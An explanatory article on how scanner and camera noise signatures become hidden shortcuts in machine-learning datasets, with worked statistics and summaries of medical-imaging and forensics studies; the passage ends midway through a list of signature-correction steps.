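# Device noise as a hidden shortcut in machine learning datasets collected on different machines

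## What it means for a model to learn the machine

Scanners, cameras, microphones and other recording instruments leave small, repeatable traces in their data. A device signature, which some studies call a fingerprint, is the trace left by a particular machine, its settings or its software. Its sources include uneven sensors, reconstruction software and file compression. People usually cannot detect it, but a machine-learning model often can. The signature is harmless when the machine is unrelated to the answer the model should give. But if one machine recorded more of one class than another machine did, a model can score well by recognising the machine. Medical imaging is especially prone to this problem because hospitals buy different scanners and treat different patients.

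A hypothetical dataset for training a model to detect cancer contains 1,000 scans, half from the scanner at a cancer clinic and half from the scanner at a screening centre. Most people scanned at the clinic have cancer, and most people scanned at the screening centre do not.

| | Cancer | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic's scanner | 375 | 125 | 500 |
| Screening centre's scanner | 125 | 375 | 500 |
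| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Suppose a model ignores the anatomy. It identifies which scanner made the image, then answers "cancer" for the clinic and "healthy" for the screening centre. It gets 375 + 375 = 750 of the 1,000 scans right, which is 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The phi coefficient measures how strongly machine and label go together. Call the four inner cells of the table a, b, c and d, reading left to right and then down. The formula is:

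phi = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

The brackets under the root are the row and column totals. For the invented dataset, the numerator is 375 × 375 − 125 × 125 = 125,000 and the denominator is √(500 × 500 × 500 × 500) = 250,000, so phi = 0.5. A phi of 0 means both scanners recorded the same proportion of patients. A phi of 1 means the clinic's scanner recorded every patient and the other scanner recorded every healthy person. A negative phi means the other scanner recorded the higher proportion of patients. When both scanners recorded the same number of people and the two classes are equal in size, as here, the scanner-only rule is right (1 + phi)/2 of the time.

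Developers normally split their data at random into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which they hold back to check it. This catches a model that has only memorised its examples, but it doesn't catch the scanner rule, because both sets have the same three-to-one ratio and the rule scores about 75% on each. The rule is useless at a hospital with only one scanner, where it gives every patient the same prediction.

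Accuracy is a poor measure when a disease is rare, so medical studies often report the AUROC instead, which is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The scanner rule correctly ranks a random cancer patient above a random healthy person when the patient comes from the clinic and the healthy person from the screening centre, which happens in 56.25% of pairs (0.75 × 0.75). In another 37.5%, both were scanned on the same machine and tie. Counting those ties as half, the AUROC is 0.5625 + 0.1875 = 0.75.

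Real datasets can be worse than this. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% were positive for pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. That is much higher than in the invented dataset, yet phi, calculated from their counts, is almost the same at about 0.49. The lopsided totals limit phi. Only about a tenth of the pooled images were positive while more than a quarter came from Mount Sinai, so phi could not have exceeded 0.55 even if every positive image had come from there. Phi values from datasets with very different totals are therefore not directly comparable.

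### Shortcuts and confounders

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros had a classifier guess which of 12 image collections a picture came from, a task they called Name That Dataset. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. They attributed much of this to content, because some collections favoured city scenes and others favoured single objects. Liu and He repeated the test in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) with a modern network and three huge web collections, and reached 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% by chance.

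Content explains that newer score poorly. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, traced much of it to faint marks of an image's original size, which survive when software resizes every picture to the same dimensions. When they gave trained networks 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures, each 100 pixels square, each network assigned between 746 and 831 of them to the one collection where that size is common. These marks are not a device signature, but they too are technical traces that viewers overlook and that identify an image's source.

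Such a residue is a shortcut when it predicts the label in the collected data but has no bearing on the intended task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard illustration, in which a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures laid out in the same way, but did no better than chance once position no longer predicted the shape. At least three rules fitted the training pictures: shape, position, and number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The training data did not show which rule was intended. A cancer model trained on data from the two scanners has the same problem, but its developers cannot see the residue that predicts the label.

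*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of this literature, distinguishes misleading links that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so a link between bird and background would appear in any representative collection of photographs. The link between scanner and cancer comes mostly from how people assembled the dataset, and a different collection plan could have avoided it. The survey uses the word "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on the link, though many papers use the term more loosely.

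Machine-learning papers use the word confounder even more loosely. Strictly, a confounder is a common cause that makes two things correlate. *Detect and Correct Bias in Multi-Site Neuroimaging Datasets* (Wachinger, Rieckmann and Pölsterl, 2020) gives the example of grey hair and Alzheimer's disease, which are correlated because age causes both. The clinic's scanner hardly fits that definition, because it does not cause cancer. It leaves a signature on its images, and that signature predicts illness because people go to the clinic when they are ill. Papers that call the scanner a confounder often use the word to mean only that it offers a shortcut.

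### Detectability and utility

A machine can mislead a model only if two conditions hold, which Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) call utility and detectability in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*. Utility is how much knowing the machine helps predict the label. Detectability is how well the machine can be identified from the data alone.

Scanner differences cause harm only when the scanner is correlated with the diagnosis and the image reveals which scanner produced it. If each scanner in the invented dataset had 250 patients and 250 healthy people, with signatures as strong as before, phi would be 0. A model could identify the scanner every time, but this wouldn't help it predict the diagnosis. If the dataset kept the original split of 375 and 125 but the two scanners produced indistinguishable images, anyone who knew the scanner could still guess the diagnosis correctly 75% of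 the time. The model couldn't use this correlation, because it receives only the image, which wouldn't reveal the scanner.

The pooled chest X-rays met both conditions. The hospital an X-ray came from was a good predictor of pneumonia, and a network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai.

In a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, Drenkow and colleagues found that image height, image width and year of collection had the highest combination of utility and detectability, ahead of age and sex. These three features are unrelated to skin, but each can indicate which camera or clinic an image came from. Skin colour was easier to detect than age but almost useless for predicting whether a lesion was malignant. A genuine sign of disease also scores high on both measures, so an audit like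 this still needs a subject expert to tell such signs from shortcuts. The audit also can't establish that a particular model relies on a feature, which requires experiments on the model itself.

### Device and site

A site is the place where people collected the data, so its effects combine those of the machine, the staff, the procedure and the population. Some of the resulting shortcuts are visible. Zech and colleagues found that their network had learned to detect the metal tokens that radiology technicians place in a corner of the X-ray. They also repeat an earlier warning that many NIH images positive for a collapsed lung contain the chest drain that treats it, so a model may learn to detect drains. A person who knows about tokens, drains or printed text can spot them and mask them, but a device signature can be present throughout the image without being visible.

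The network could identify the hospital without the tokens. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The researchers suggest that subtle differences in acquisition protocol, image processing or compression explain this. The count probably overstates how widely the evidence was spread, since each region in the last layer of such a network also draws on pixels well outside its own square.

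Using data from only one hospital does not remove the problem. Another network identified whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from inpatient wards or the emergency department, and made no errors on 6,254 test images. Zech and colleagues discovered only afterwards that the wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The archive also stored the Fujifilm images in inverted colours, with distinctive text on them. The patients differed too, with pneumonia more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

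*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) distinguishes several kinds of shift between datasets, treating an image as an imperfect measurement of a person's anatomy. In acquisition shift, the same anatomy yields a different image because the scanner, resolution, contrast or protocol has changed. In population shift, the people differ, for instance in age or diet. In prevalence shift, the proportion of sick people differs, and in annotation shift, experts label the same image differently. Acquisition shift includes both device signatures and the effects of choices that staff make. Tissue slides also vary because laboratories stain the tissue differently before scanning.

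Studies that compare sites rarely achieve this separation. In a test called Name That Dataset, Wachinger and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of 17 studies a brain scan came from, using only measurements of brain volume and cortical thickness. It was right 71.5% of the time, against 7.8% by chance after allowing for the studies' unequal sizes. Using only age and sex gave 37.9%, so a good part of the result reflects whom each study recruited. The rest may not all come from scanners, because age and sex capture only some of the differences between groups of volunteers.

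Hip X-rays have the same problem. In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) identified the scanner model from the image with an AUROC of 1.00. Their fracture detector reached an AUROC of 0.77 on a test set with equal numbers of fractured and unfractured hips. This fell to 0.67 when they chose unfractured cases that resembled the fractured ones in patient traits such as age, weight and recent falls, and to 0.52, no better than guessing, when they also matched on hospital variables. The hospital variables included the scanner, the department and the date, so the drop cannot be attributed to the scanner alone. Such a drop is not inevitable, since another group's fracture detector kept an AUROC of 0.99 when Badgeley and colleagues tested it in a similar way, though they had fewer variables to match on.

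Even a study designed around the scanner problem can end up measuring differences between sites. *Avoiding shortcut-learning by mutual information minimization in deep learning-based MR image processing* (Fay, Yang and colleagues, 2023) starts from the example of a hospital that scans mostly men on an old, noisy machine and mostly women on a newer one, so that a model can tell the sexes apart by the noise. The experiment used 8,326 brain scans from a British and a German cohort. The researchers arranged the training data so that 90% of the women came from the British cohort and 10% from the German one, with the reverse for men, which is a phi of 0.8 if the groups were equal in size. An ordinary network's accuracy at predicting sex dropped by 15% when they reversed the proportions. However, both cohorts had used the same model of scanner, a Siemens Skyra, so the network may have picked up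 differences between individual machines or their settings, or between British and German volunteers. The drop is good evidence that the network relied on the site, but only indirect evidence that it relied on the device.

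## How machine noise enters the data and why a network can read it

A digital camera is the easiest instrument to follow from signal to file. Its sensor is a grid of pixels, each of which turns light into a voltage that the camera records as a number. Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan, in *Detecting Digital Image Forgeries Using Sensor Pattern Noise*, describe this step with an equation that, slightly simplified, is:

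y = (1 + K)x + D + n

In this equation, x is the value a perfect pixel would record, and y is the value the real pixel records. K is the pixel's gain error, so a pixel with K = 0.005 reads 0.5% too high. D is an offset that the pixel adds even in darkness, because a small "dark current" leaks through it. The last term, n, is random noise that differs in every picture. Some of it comes from the light, which arrives as separate photons, and some from the electronics that read the voltage.

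K and D differ between pixels but hardly change from one picture to the next, so they form a fixed pattern across the image. The gain part of this pattern, called photo response non-uniformity (PRNU), comes from impurities in the silicon and small manufacturing errors. Even sensors from the same silicon wafer have different patterns (Bennabhaktula, Alegre and colleagues, 2020, *Device-based Image Matching with Similarity Learning by Convolutional Neural Networks*).

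The gain error multiplies the light, so its effect grows with brightness. With K = 0.005, it adds one grey level where x is 200, but only 0.05 where x is 10. It disappears where the light saturates the sensor, since every pixel there records the maximum. The offset doesn't depend on the scene, but it does depend on exposure time, temperature and the camera's ISO setting (its amplification). *Temporal Image Forensics* (Jöchl and Uhl, 2025) therefore multiplies D by a factor for those conditions. Some cameras take a second picture with the shutter closed and subtract it, which removes most of the offset pattern. Correcting the gain pattern requires a picture of perfectly even light, which is hard to produce inside a consumer camera.

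Software then changes the readings before the camera saves a file. Most sensors sit behind a mosaic of colour filters, so each pixel measures only one colour and the software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. It also adjusts the colours, sharpens the picture and usually compresses it as a JPEG. These steps blur the sensor's own pattern and add other patterns that are common to every camera with the same software.

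Forensic investigators use the gain pattern to link photographs to cameras. They run a denoising filter on a photograph and subtract the result from the original, which leaves a residual of mostly noise. They then average the residuals of many photographs from one camera, which cancels the random noise and the remains of the scenes but leaves the fixed pattern. Lukáš and his co-authors used 300 photographs per camera and recommended more than 50. To test a new photograph, they correlated its residual with the camera's pattern.

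They used this method to find forged parts of pictures, where the expected pattern is missing. It flagged all six forgeries they had made, even after JPEG compression at quality 70. In two of these, they had copied an animal, a duck in one and a woodchuck in the other, from elsewhere in the same photograph. Although the copy came from the same camera, it carried the noise of the pixels that had recorded it, which didn't match the pattern expected at its new position.

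In *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification* (2009), Goljan, Fridrich and Filler later tested camera identification on more than a million Flickr pictures taken with 6,896 cameras of 150 models. *Forensic Camera Identification* (2024) credits that study with standardising the technique for use in court.

### Counterparts in other instruments

A CT scanner rotates an X-ray source and a bank of detectors around the patient, and software computes cross-sectional images from the measurements. A detector element with the wrong gain produces a ring in the image, so technicians recalibrate the detectors regularly. The texture of the noise is harder to remove. The software applies a filter, or kernel, that sets the balance between detail and noise. A sharp kernel keeps fine detail along with fine-grained noise, while a smooth one suppresses both and leaves coarser grain. Physicists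 describe this texture with a noise power spectrum, which shows how much of the noise is fine and how much coarse.

Software can affect a CT scanner's noise more than hardware does, so a hospital can change the scanner's noise signature without replacing any part. *Task‐based evaluation of axial and multiplanar reconstructions in computed tomography* compared scanners from Canon, GE and Siemens and found that the kernel, a filter applied during image reconstruction, was the main influence on noise texture within a slice. In *Evaluation of deep-learning iterative reconstruction combined with high-frequency kernels in CT*, deep-learning reconstruction reduced the noise in images made with a lung kernel by a factor of 1.9 to 2.8. A different noise-reduction setting made the grain coarser, lowering its average frequency from 0.474 to 0.382 cycles per millimetre at the lowest dose.

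Scanner hardware still affects the noise. *Image texture and radiation dose properties in CT* (Mozejko, Andersen and colleagues, 2016) found that a Toshiba scanner produced 74% to 82% as much visible noise as a GE scanner, depending on the dose and kernel, when both scanned the same test object at the same doses. *Quantitation of clinical feedback on image quality differences* found that one scanner model was noisier than another but had almost the same texture, with a mean frequency of 3.4 cycles per centimetre on both.

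Noise level depends on both the scanner and its settings, so a brand does not have one characteristic noise level. In *Evaluation of Radiation Dose and Image Quality in Clinical Routine Protocols*, a Siemens scanner had the least noise of three brands with the brain protocol, and a Neusoft scanner had the least with the chest and abdomen protocols.

In *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization*, Amirian, Bach and colleagues (2025) scanned a single paper-and-ink model of a human torso instead of patients. They used 13 scanners from four manufacturers, with settings as similar as the machines allowed. Texture differed visibly between manufacturers in side-by-side images. Anatomy could not have caused these differences, because every scanner imaged the same model.

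An MRI scanner records radio signals from hydrogen nuclei through receiver coils placed around the body. Each coil picks up nearby tissue more strongly than distant tissue, so the arrangement of coils makes brightness vary gradually across the image, a smooth counterpart of K. A stronger magnet gives more signal relative to the noise and changes the contrast between tissues. The scanner collects its data as spatial frequencies in a grid called k-space, and software converts them into an image.

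*The K-Space Signature* (2026) extracted noise patterns from scans and compared them between machines. Two GE models, the SIGNA EXCITE and the SIGNA HDx, had almost identical patterns, with a similarity of 0.97, while patterns from different manufacturers were negatively correlated. The patterns in computer-generated scans resembled those from Siemens machines, which the paper attributes to the generator's training images. If so, a generator can reproduce a device's signature in the images it creates.

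Slide scanners photograph stained tissue through a microscope, and the camera, lens and lamp all leave traces in the image. The lens determines how sharp the cell edges are, and the lamp and colour correction tint the whole image. The scanner usually photographs the slide in strips or tiles, and joining them can leave seams. JPEG compression then divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off the fine detail in each by an amount that depends on the scanner's settings.

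A microphone's gain error varies with frequency instead of position. A microphone that is slightly more sensitive to high frequencies than to low ones makes the high frequencies too loud relative to the low ones in every recording, whoever is speaking. Its electronics add a faint hiss, and nearby power lines can add a hum. Phones and recording software often discard the highest frequencies to save space, so two recordings of the same voice may have different upper frequency limits.

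### Which traces belong to what

These traces differ in how widely machines share them and how long they last.

| Source of the trace | Examples | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | Pixel gains, defective pixels, a microphone's individual response | Repair, recalibration or a new part |
| A model or maker | Lens design, colour filters, coil layout | Buying a different model |
| Software and settings | CT kernel, noise reduction, JPEG quality | Updates and staff decisions |
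| Ageing | New pixel defects, dust on the sensor | Time, use and cleaning |

In recent phones, the trace left by the software can hide the trace left by the individual phone. Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, tested 30 phones from Google, Samsung and Apple. They estimated each phone's pattern from 20 photographs, then compared 20 more with the patterns of phones of the same model and software version. Photographs often matched the wrong phone with a high score, because phones with the same software share part of their pattern. The score used was the standard one, which divides the squared correlation at the correct alignment by the average squared correlation at other alignments.

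The problem was worst for the iPhone 17 Pro Max running iOS 26.1. With a threshold that wrongly accepted 5% of mismatches, the standard score linked only 11.2% of photographs to the phone that took them. The researchers then subtracted each photograph's average score against the other phones in its group, which cancelled much of the shared part, and the figure rose to 93.8%. Other models gained less. The Google Pixel 10 Pro, for example, rose from 50.8% to 60.0%. The individual phone's trace had survived, but the test overstates how well the method works. The true phone was always among the candidates, so its high score raised the average subtracted from every wrong one, and no group had more than six phones.

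A trace shared by many phones makes it harder for an investigator to identify one of them, but it is enough to create a shortcut. If all the photographs of healthy skin came from iPhones and all those of diseased skin from Samsung phones, a model could separate the two groups by phone brand without telling one iPhone from another.

The software that leaves the trace doesn't have to run on the camera. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025), by Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río, found that several Galaxy models share diagonal patterns, which cause false matches between cameras. The paper also cites earlier work by Butora and Bas, who traced many false matches between professional-style cameras to a pattern that Adobe software adds when it develops raw files. Two hospitals with identical cameras could therefore produce distinguishable archives if they exported their pictures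 with different programs.

Signatures also change with age. Pixels fail at a roughly steady rate, and most failed pixels are "hot", meaning they have an unusually large dark current. Jöchl and Uhl describe an experiment with sensors kept near sea level, in an underground laboratory, in a mountain laboratory at 3,450 metres and on aircraft. Neutrons from cosmic rays were about ten times denser on the mountain than at sea level and about 100 times denser in flight, and defects increased roughly in proportion.

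The number of defects visible in a picture depends on the camera settings. In one study, the number of noticeable defects rose from 34 at ISO 100 to 250 at ISO 1600. In a separate dataset, two cameras showed no new defects at ISO 3200, probably because their software hides them at high settings. Dust also builds up on the sensors of cameras with interchangeable lenses and casts small shadows until someone cleans it off.

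Using images from a single machine is only a partial safeguard. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) kept only the breast images from the main one of two machines, which left 1,880 images from 308 patients, on the reasoning that whatever a classifier found would then have to reflect tissue rather than the scanner. This removes differences between the two machines, but one machine can have different software, calibration or settings in different years, and these would still predict the diagnosis if the hospital's mix of patients changed over the same period.

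### Why a pattern too faint to see is easy to detect

Suppose a camera photographs an evenly lit grey wall whose brightness is x = 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The camera's pixel gains vary with a standard deviation of s_K = 0.005, so the fixed pattern has a standard deviation of 128 × 0.005 = 0.64 grey levels. The random noise has a standard deviation of s_n = 5 grey levels, almost eight times as much, so nobody looking at the picture would see the pattern.

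Someone who already knows the pattern can test for it by multiplying each pixel's deviation from 128 by that pixel's K and adding up the products. If the picture came from this camera, the pattern contributes K × 128K = 128K² at each pixel. This is never negative, so over N pixels the contributions build up to about N × x × s_K². The random noise contributes positive and negative products that largely cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of only s_n × s_K × √N. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the separation, d′, between pictures that contain the pattern and pictures that don't, measured in standard deviations:

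d′ = x s_K √N / s_n

For a picture of a million pixels, d′ = 0.64 × 1,000 / 5 = 128. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels gives a d′ of about 13, which is still enough for practically no errors. Real photographs are harder, because denoising never removes the scene completely. If the leftover detail behaved like random noise and raised s_n to 20, d′ for a million pixels would drop to 32.

This calculation requires knowing each pixel's position on the sensor. Shifting the picture by one pixel pairs every deviation with the wrong K, and the products cancel, much as they did for the copied duck. An investigator can correct for a shift by trying every possible alignment. This is harder for a network, since developers often train on random crops and resize their images. Bennabhaktula and colleagues gave their network whole pictures partly so that it could learn where features were located. Across 31 cameras,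 the network was 85% accurate at judging whether two photographs came from the same camera. The pictures showed only two indoor scenes, so their subject matter gave little help in telling the cameras apart.

A network can also identify a machine from the strength of its noise, which does not require the images to be aligned. Suppose one scanner's noise has a standard deviation of 5.0 and another's has 5.1, a difference of 2%. A standard deviation estimated from N independent pixels has a relative standard error of about 1/√(2N). A patch of 256 by 256 pixels has N = 65,536, so the standard error is about 0.28%, and the 2% difference is about seven standard errors. A cut-off halfway between the two scanners would assign fewer than one patch in 5,000 to the wrong one. Shifting the patch does not change this separation, and cropping away half of the patch still leaves a difference of about five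 standard errors.

Real scans depart from these assumptions. Noise in neighbouring pixels of a CT image is correlated, so 65,536 pixels provide less evidence than the same number of independent measurements. If they were equivalent to only a quarter as many independent measurements, the separation would be about 3.6 standard errors. Noise also varies with the patient. Mozejko and colleagues found that it changed significantly when they added rings to their test object to imitate larger bodies. That variation could hide a 2% difference between scanners. However, noise in the two scanners they studied differed by 18% to 26% without the rings.

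People can notice some differences in noise texture, but in *Perceptual thresholds for differences in CT noise texture*, radiologists were no better than other observers at detecting them. If a radiologist inspects a dataset and sees no difference between its scanners, that is only weak evidence that the scanners are indistinguishable.

Convolutional networks, a standard type for images, are well suited to this kind of measurement. They slide small filters across the picture and compute a weighted sum at each position. A filter that subtracts the average of the surrounding pixels from the central one removes most of the smooth anatomy and leaves mostly noise. Networks usually then set negative values to zero, which prevents the positive and negative values from cancelling when the output is averaged. If the noise follows a bell curve, the average, including the zeros, is about 0.4 times the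 standard deviation of the filtered noise, so a scanner with 2% more noise gives a 2% higher average.

One filter of this kind would separate the two scanners by about 3.5 standard errors over the same patch if its outputs were independent. A second filter with all its signs reversed captures the other half of the noise, and together they reach about 6.8, nearly the separation that the standard deviation gives. Overlap between neighbouring filter positions lowers both figures somewhat. Other filters respond to finer or coarser grain, and their averages form a rough noise power spectrum. A network trained to detect disease can compute such averages from the start, and training will make use of them if noise helps to predict the label.

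Jöchl and Uhl note that pooling, which merges neighbouring values to shrink the image inside a network, can blur away faint noise. For this reason, one network they used, which was designed to find messages hidden in pictures, has no pooling in its first seven layers. Shrinking an image before the network receives it has a similar effect on fine grain, though coarse grain, colour and brightness patterns may survive.

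### Naming the manufacturer of a CT scanner

An early experiment showed that a small network can identify a scanner's manufacturer from head CT scans. In *Name that manufacturer*, Biondetti, Gauriau and colleagues (2020) collected 782 scans from two Boston hospitals, half from GE scanners and half from Siemens scanners, with similar patient ages and sex ratios in each half. Their network had three blocks, each with one layer of 3-by-3 filters followed by normalisation and pooling. It had to name the manufacturer from three randomly chosen slices of a scan.

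The researchers' two groups of networks averaged 98.1% and 98.9% accuracy on the 162 test scans, and neither group misclassified any Siemens scans. The manufacturers' images were therefore easy to tell apart, but the result doesn't isolate the cause. The researchers suggest protocols, reconstruction and image processing as possible causes. When a scan lacked the standard 5-millimetre slices, they computed them from thinner ones, which smooths the noise. If one manufacturer's scans needed this more often, the networks could have detected the smoothing.

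The researchers then tested whether the difference affected another task. They inserted an artificial sphere, resembling a tumour or a bleed, into half of each manufacturer's scans and trained larger networks to detect it. In the easy version, every sphere had a radius of 21 to 26 millimetres. In the medium version, 20% of the spheres were smaller and fainter, and in the hard version, 35% were smaller. The table gives the results for networks trained only on GE scans. Specificity is the share of sphere-free scans that a network classifies as clear, and sensitivity is the share of spheres it detects.

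| Task | Specificity on GE | Specificity on Siemens | Sensitivity on GE | Sensitivity on Siemens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97.9% | 66.3% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Medium | 92.1% | 47.9% | 93.1% | 91.5% |
| Hard | 83.3% | 45.8% | 92.7% | 89.4% |

On Siemens scans, the GE-trained networks still detected most of the spheres, but they also gave false positives on many scans that had none. In the medium and hard tasks, they ranked Siemens scans about as well as networks trained on scans from both manufacturers, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.78 compared with 0.86 and 0.76. Much of the lost specificity therefore probably came from a general rise in their scores, which pushed scans without spheres over the threshold. This explanation fits the easy task less well, because the AUROC there was 0.92, compared with 0.99 after mixed training.

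The networks did worse on an unfamiliar brand of scanner, which demonstrates acquisition shift. None of them was using the manufacturer as a shortcut, because spheres were equally common in GE and Siemens scans (phi was 0) and the GE-trained networks had seen only one brand.

The effect was also lopsided. Networks trained only on Siemens scans did about equally well on both brands in the easy task and better on GE than on Siemens scans in the medium task. In the hard task, they found 27% of the spheres in GE scans and 43% in Siemens scans. Training succeeded only half as often on Siemens scans alone as on GE scans alone. The researchers trained about 300 networks in total and kept the best six for each condition. Specificity for each manufacturer was measured on only 41 sphere-free test scans. The drops on Siemens scans are large enough to take seriously, but their exact sizes may differ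 at other hospitals.

The scanner's manufacturer mattered much less in a simpler task, outlining the brain within the skull. Networks trained on GE scans achieved an overlap with the correct outline of 0.969 on GE scans and 0.966 on Siemens scans, where 1 is perfect. The researchers concluded that manufacturer differences matter most when the task is difficult.

### Recognising the source without device noise

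A network's ability to name the source of an image does not prove that it reads device noise. Liu and He's network recognised which of three web collections a photograph came from. They suspected it might rely on traces of JPEG compression or colour rounding, so they corrupted the pictures to destroy those traces, then trained and tested new networks on the corrupted versions.

| Corruption | Accuracy |
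|---|---|
| None | 84.7% |
| Strong colour changes | 80.2% |
| Strong added noise | 75.1% |
| Strong blur | 78.1% |
| Shrinking to 64 by 64 pixels | 78.4% |
| Shrinking to 32 by 32 pixels | 68.4% |

Fine sensor noise could hardly survive when images were reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, yet the networks did twice as well as chance. The collections also included images from so many cameras that no single sensor's pattern could have appeared throughout a whole collection.

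The experiment is weaker evidence of which clues the networks did use. Liu and He applied one corruption at a time, and each left other clues intact. For example, blurring removes fine grain but preserves colour, and colour changes preserve texture. They retrained the network each time, so it could learn to use whatever clues remained. The marks of original image size that Saleknia and Sabokrou later found might have been one technical clue.

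Liu and He also asked 20 volunteers with a background in machine learning to try the same task. They could browse as many labelled examples as they liked, but averaged only 45.4% accuracy. They looked for people, white backgrounds, products and cartoons. Their low score shows that a network can use regularities that people miss, some of which may come from what the pictures contain rather than how a machine recorded them.

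The same ambiguity arises when networks estimate the age of a photograph. Jöchl and Uhl found that a network could do this equally well whether or not its training images contained strong pixel defects, the best-known sign of an ageing sensor. They then tested networks trained on one camera on pictures from others. The results across 14 cameras showed no consistent pattern, but for three of them the network worked almost as well on another camera of the same model. Pixel defects occur at random positions, so one sensor's defects are useless for dating pictures from another. Those networks had probably learned something the two cameras' pictures had in common, such as the season or location.

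## When a model predicts from the machine instead of the patient

If knowing the machine helps to predict the diagnosis in a dataset, the most accurate predictor for that dataset uses the device signature, much as a doctor takes a patient's age into account. The predictor fails on data in which the link between machine and diagnosis is weaker, absent or reversed. Working out how much an ideal predictor would use the machine gives a baseline for judging how much real networks use it.

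### What the best possible predictor would do

Suppose each scan in the invented two-scanner dataset has a score, x, that reflects only the patient's anatomy. Healthy people's scores follow a bell curve centred on −d′/2, and cancer patients' scores follow one centred on +d′/2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUROC of 0.77 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.05.

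The two kinds of evidence are easiest to combine as log odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of cancer divided by the probability of no cancer. The anatomy contributes d′x. The clinic's scanner recorded 375 patients and 125 healthy people, so it contributes ln(375/125) = ln 3, or about 1.10. The screening centre's scanner contributes −1.10. If the score does not depend on the scanner within each class, the best predictor simply adds the two:

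log odds of cancer = d′x ± ln 3

The predictor outputs "cancer" when the sum is above zero. Without the scanner term, the cut-off is x = 0 and accuracy is Φ(d′/2) = 69.9%. With the scanner term, the cut-off moves to about −1.05 for the clinic and +1.05 for the screening centre. On the clinic's scanner, the predictor detects 94.2% of cancers but clears only 29.8% of healthy people. On the screening centre's scanner, it detects 29.8% of cancers and clears 94.2% of healthy people. Three quarters of the people at each place belong to the class that the cut-off favours, so overall accuracy is 0.75 × 94.2% + 0.25 × 29.8% = 78.1%.

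The gain disappears on new data in which scanner and diagnosis are unrelated. Accuracy is then the unweighted average of 94.2% and 29.8%, which is 62.0%. If the link is reversed, so that the screening centre's scanner recorded most of the patients, accuracy drops to 45.9%, which is worse than guessing. The predictor beats one that ignores the scanner only if phi in the new data is above about 0.25.

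The same calculation for other values of phi gives these accuracies:

| Phi in training data | Same link in new data | No link | Reversed link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.9% |
| 0.25 | 72.0% | 67.9% | 63.7% |
| 0.5 | 78.1% | 62.0% | 45.9% |
| 0.75 | 87.9% | 54.1% | 20.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 0% |

The scanner matters less when the disease is easier to see. With an anatomical AUROC of 0.95 and a phi of 0.5 between scanner and disease, using the scanner raises accuracy only from 87.8% to 90.1%. A model that uses it still reaches 85.2% accuracy on data where scanner and disease are not linked.

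### Two scanners of the same model

Real networks have to learn both kinds of evidence from a limited number of examples. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of how they combine the two. Photoacoustic imaging sends short laser pulses into the body. Tissue that absorbs the light gives off ultrasound, which the scanner records and software turns into an image. How strongly blood absorbs each wavelength depends on how much oxygen it carries, so images at several wavelengths can map oxygenation.

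The researchers examined four units of one product, the MSOT Acuity Echo, which has 256 ultrasound sensors arranged in an arc. They recorded plain water with units 2, 3 and 4 and used images of human calves from units 1 and 2. Although the units were the same model, they differed in several ways:

| Source | Difference between units |
|---|---|
| Membrane on the probe | Signal strength relative to noise; depth of the skin in the image, which varies with the amount of coupling fluid |
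| Sensor electronics | Level of random thermal noise |
| Laser | Energy at each wavelength |
| Electromagnetic interference | Ring-shaped patterns from unit 1 but not unit 2 |
| Deteriorating sensors | Four broken sensors in unit 1; every eighth sensor in unit 2 responding slightly too early |

The calf images came from 295 people at University Hospital Erlangen in Germany, of whom 142 were healthy and 153 had peripheral artery disease, in which narrowed arteries cause leg pain during walking. The proportion of patients was similar on the two units (phi was about 0.05), so the researchers could create stronger links between unit and diagnosis by choosing whose images to use.

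First they tried to remove the signatures. Their correction had five steps:

1. They shifted the early signals back into line with those of neighbouring sensors.
2. They split the signals from the 64 outermost sensors into components and removed those that carried the interference. Doing this for all 256 sensors would have weakened the signal from tissue.
3. They averaged eight consecutive frames to reduce random noise.
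4. They replaced each broken sensor's signal with an estimate from the nearest working sensors.
5. They moved the skin to the same depth in every image.

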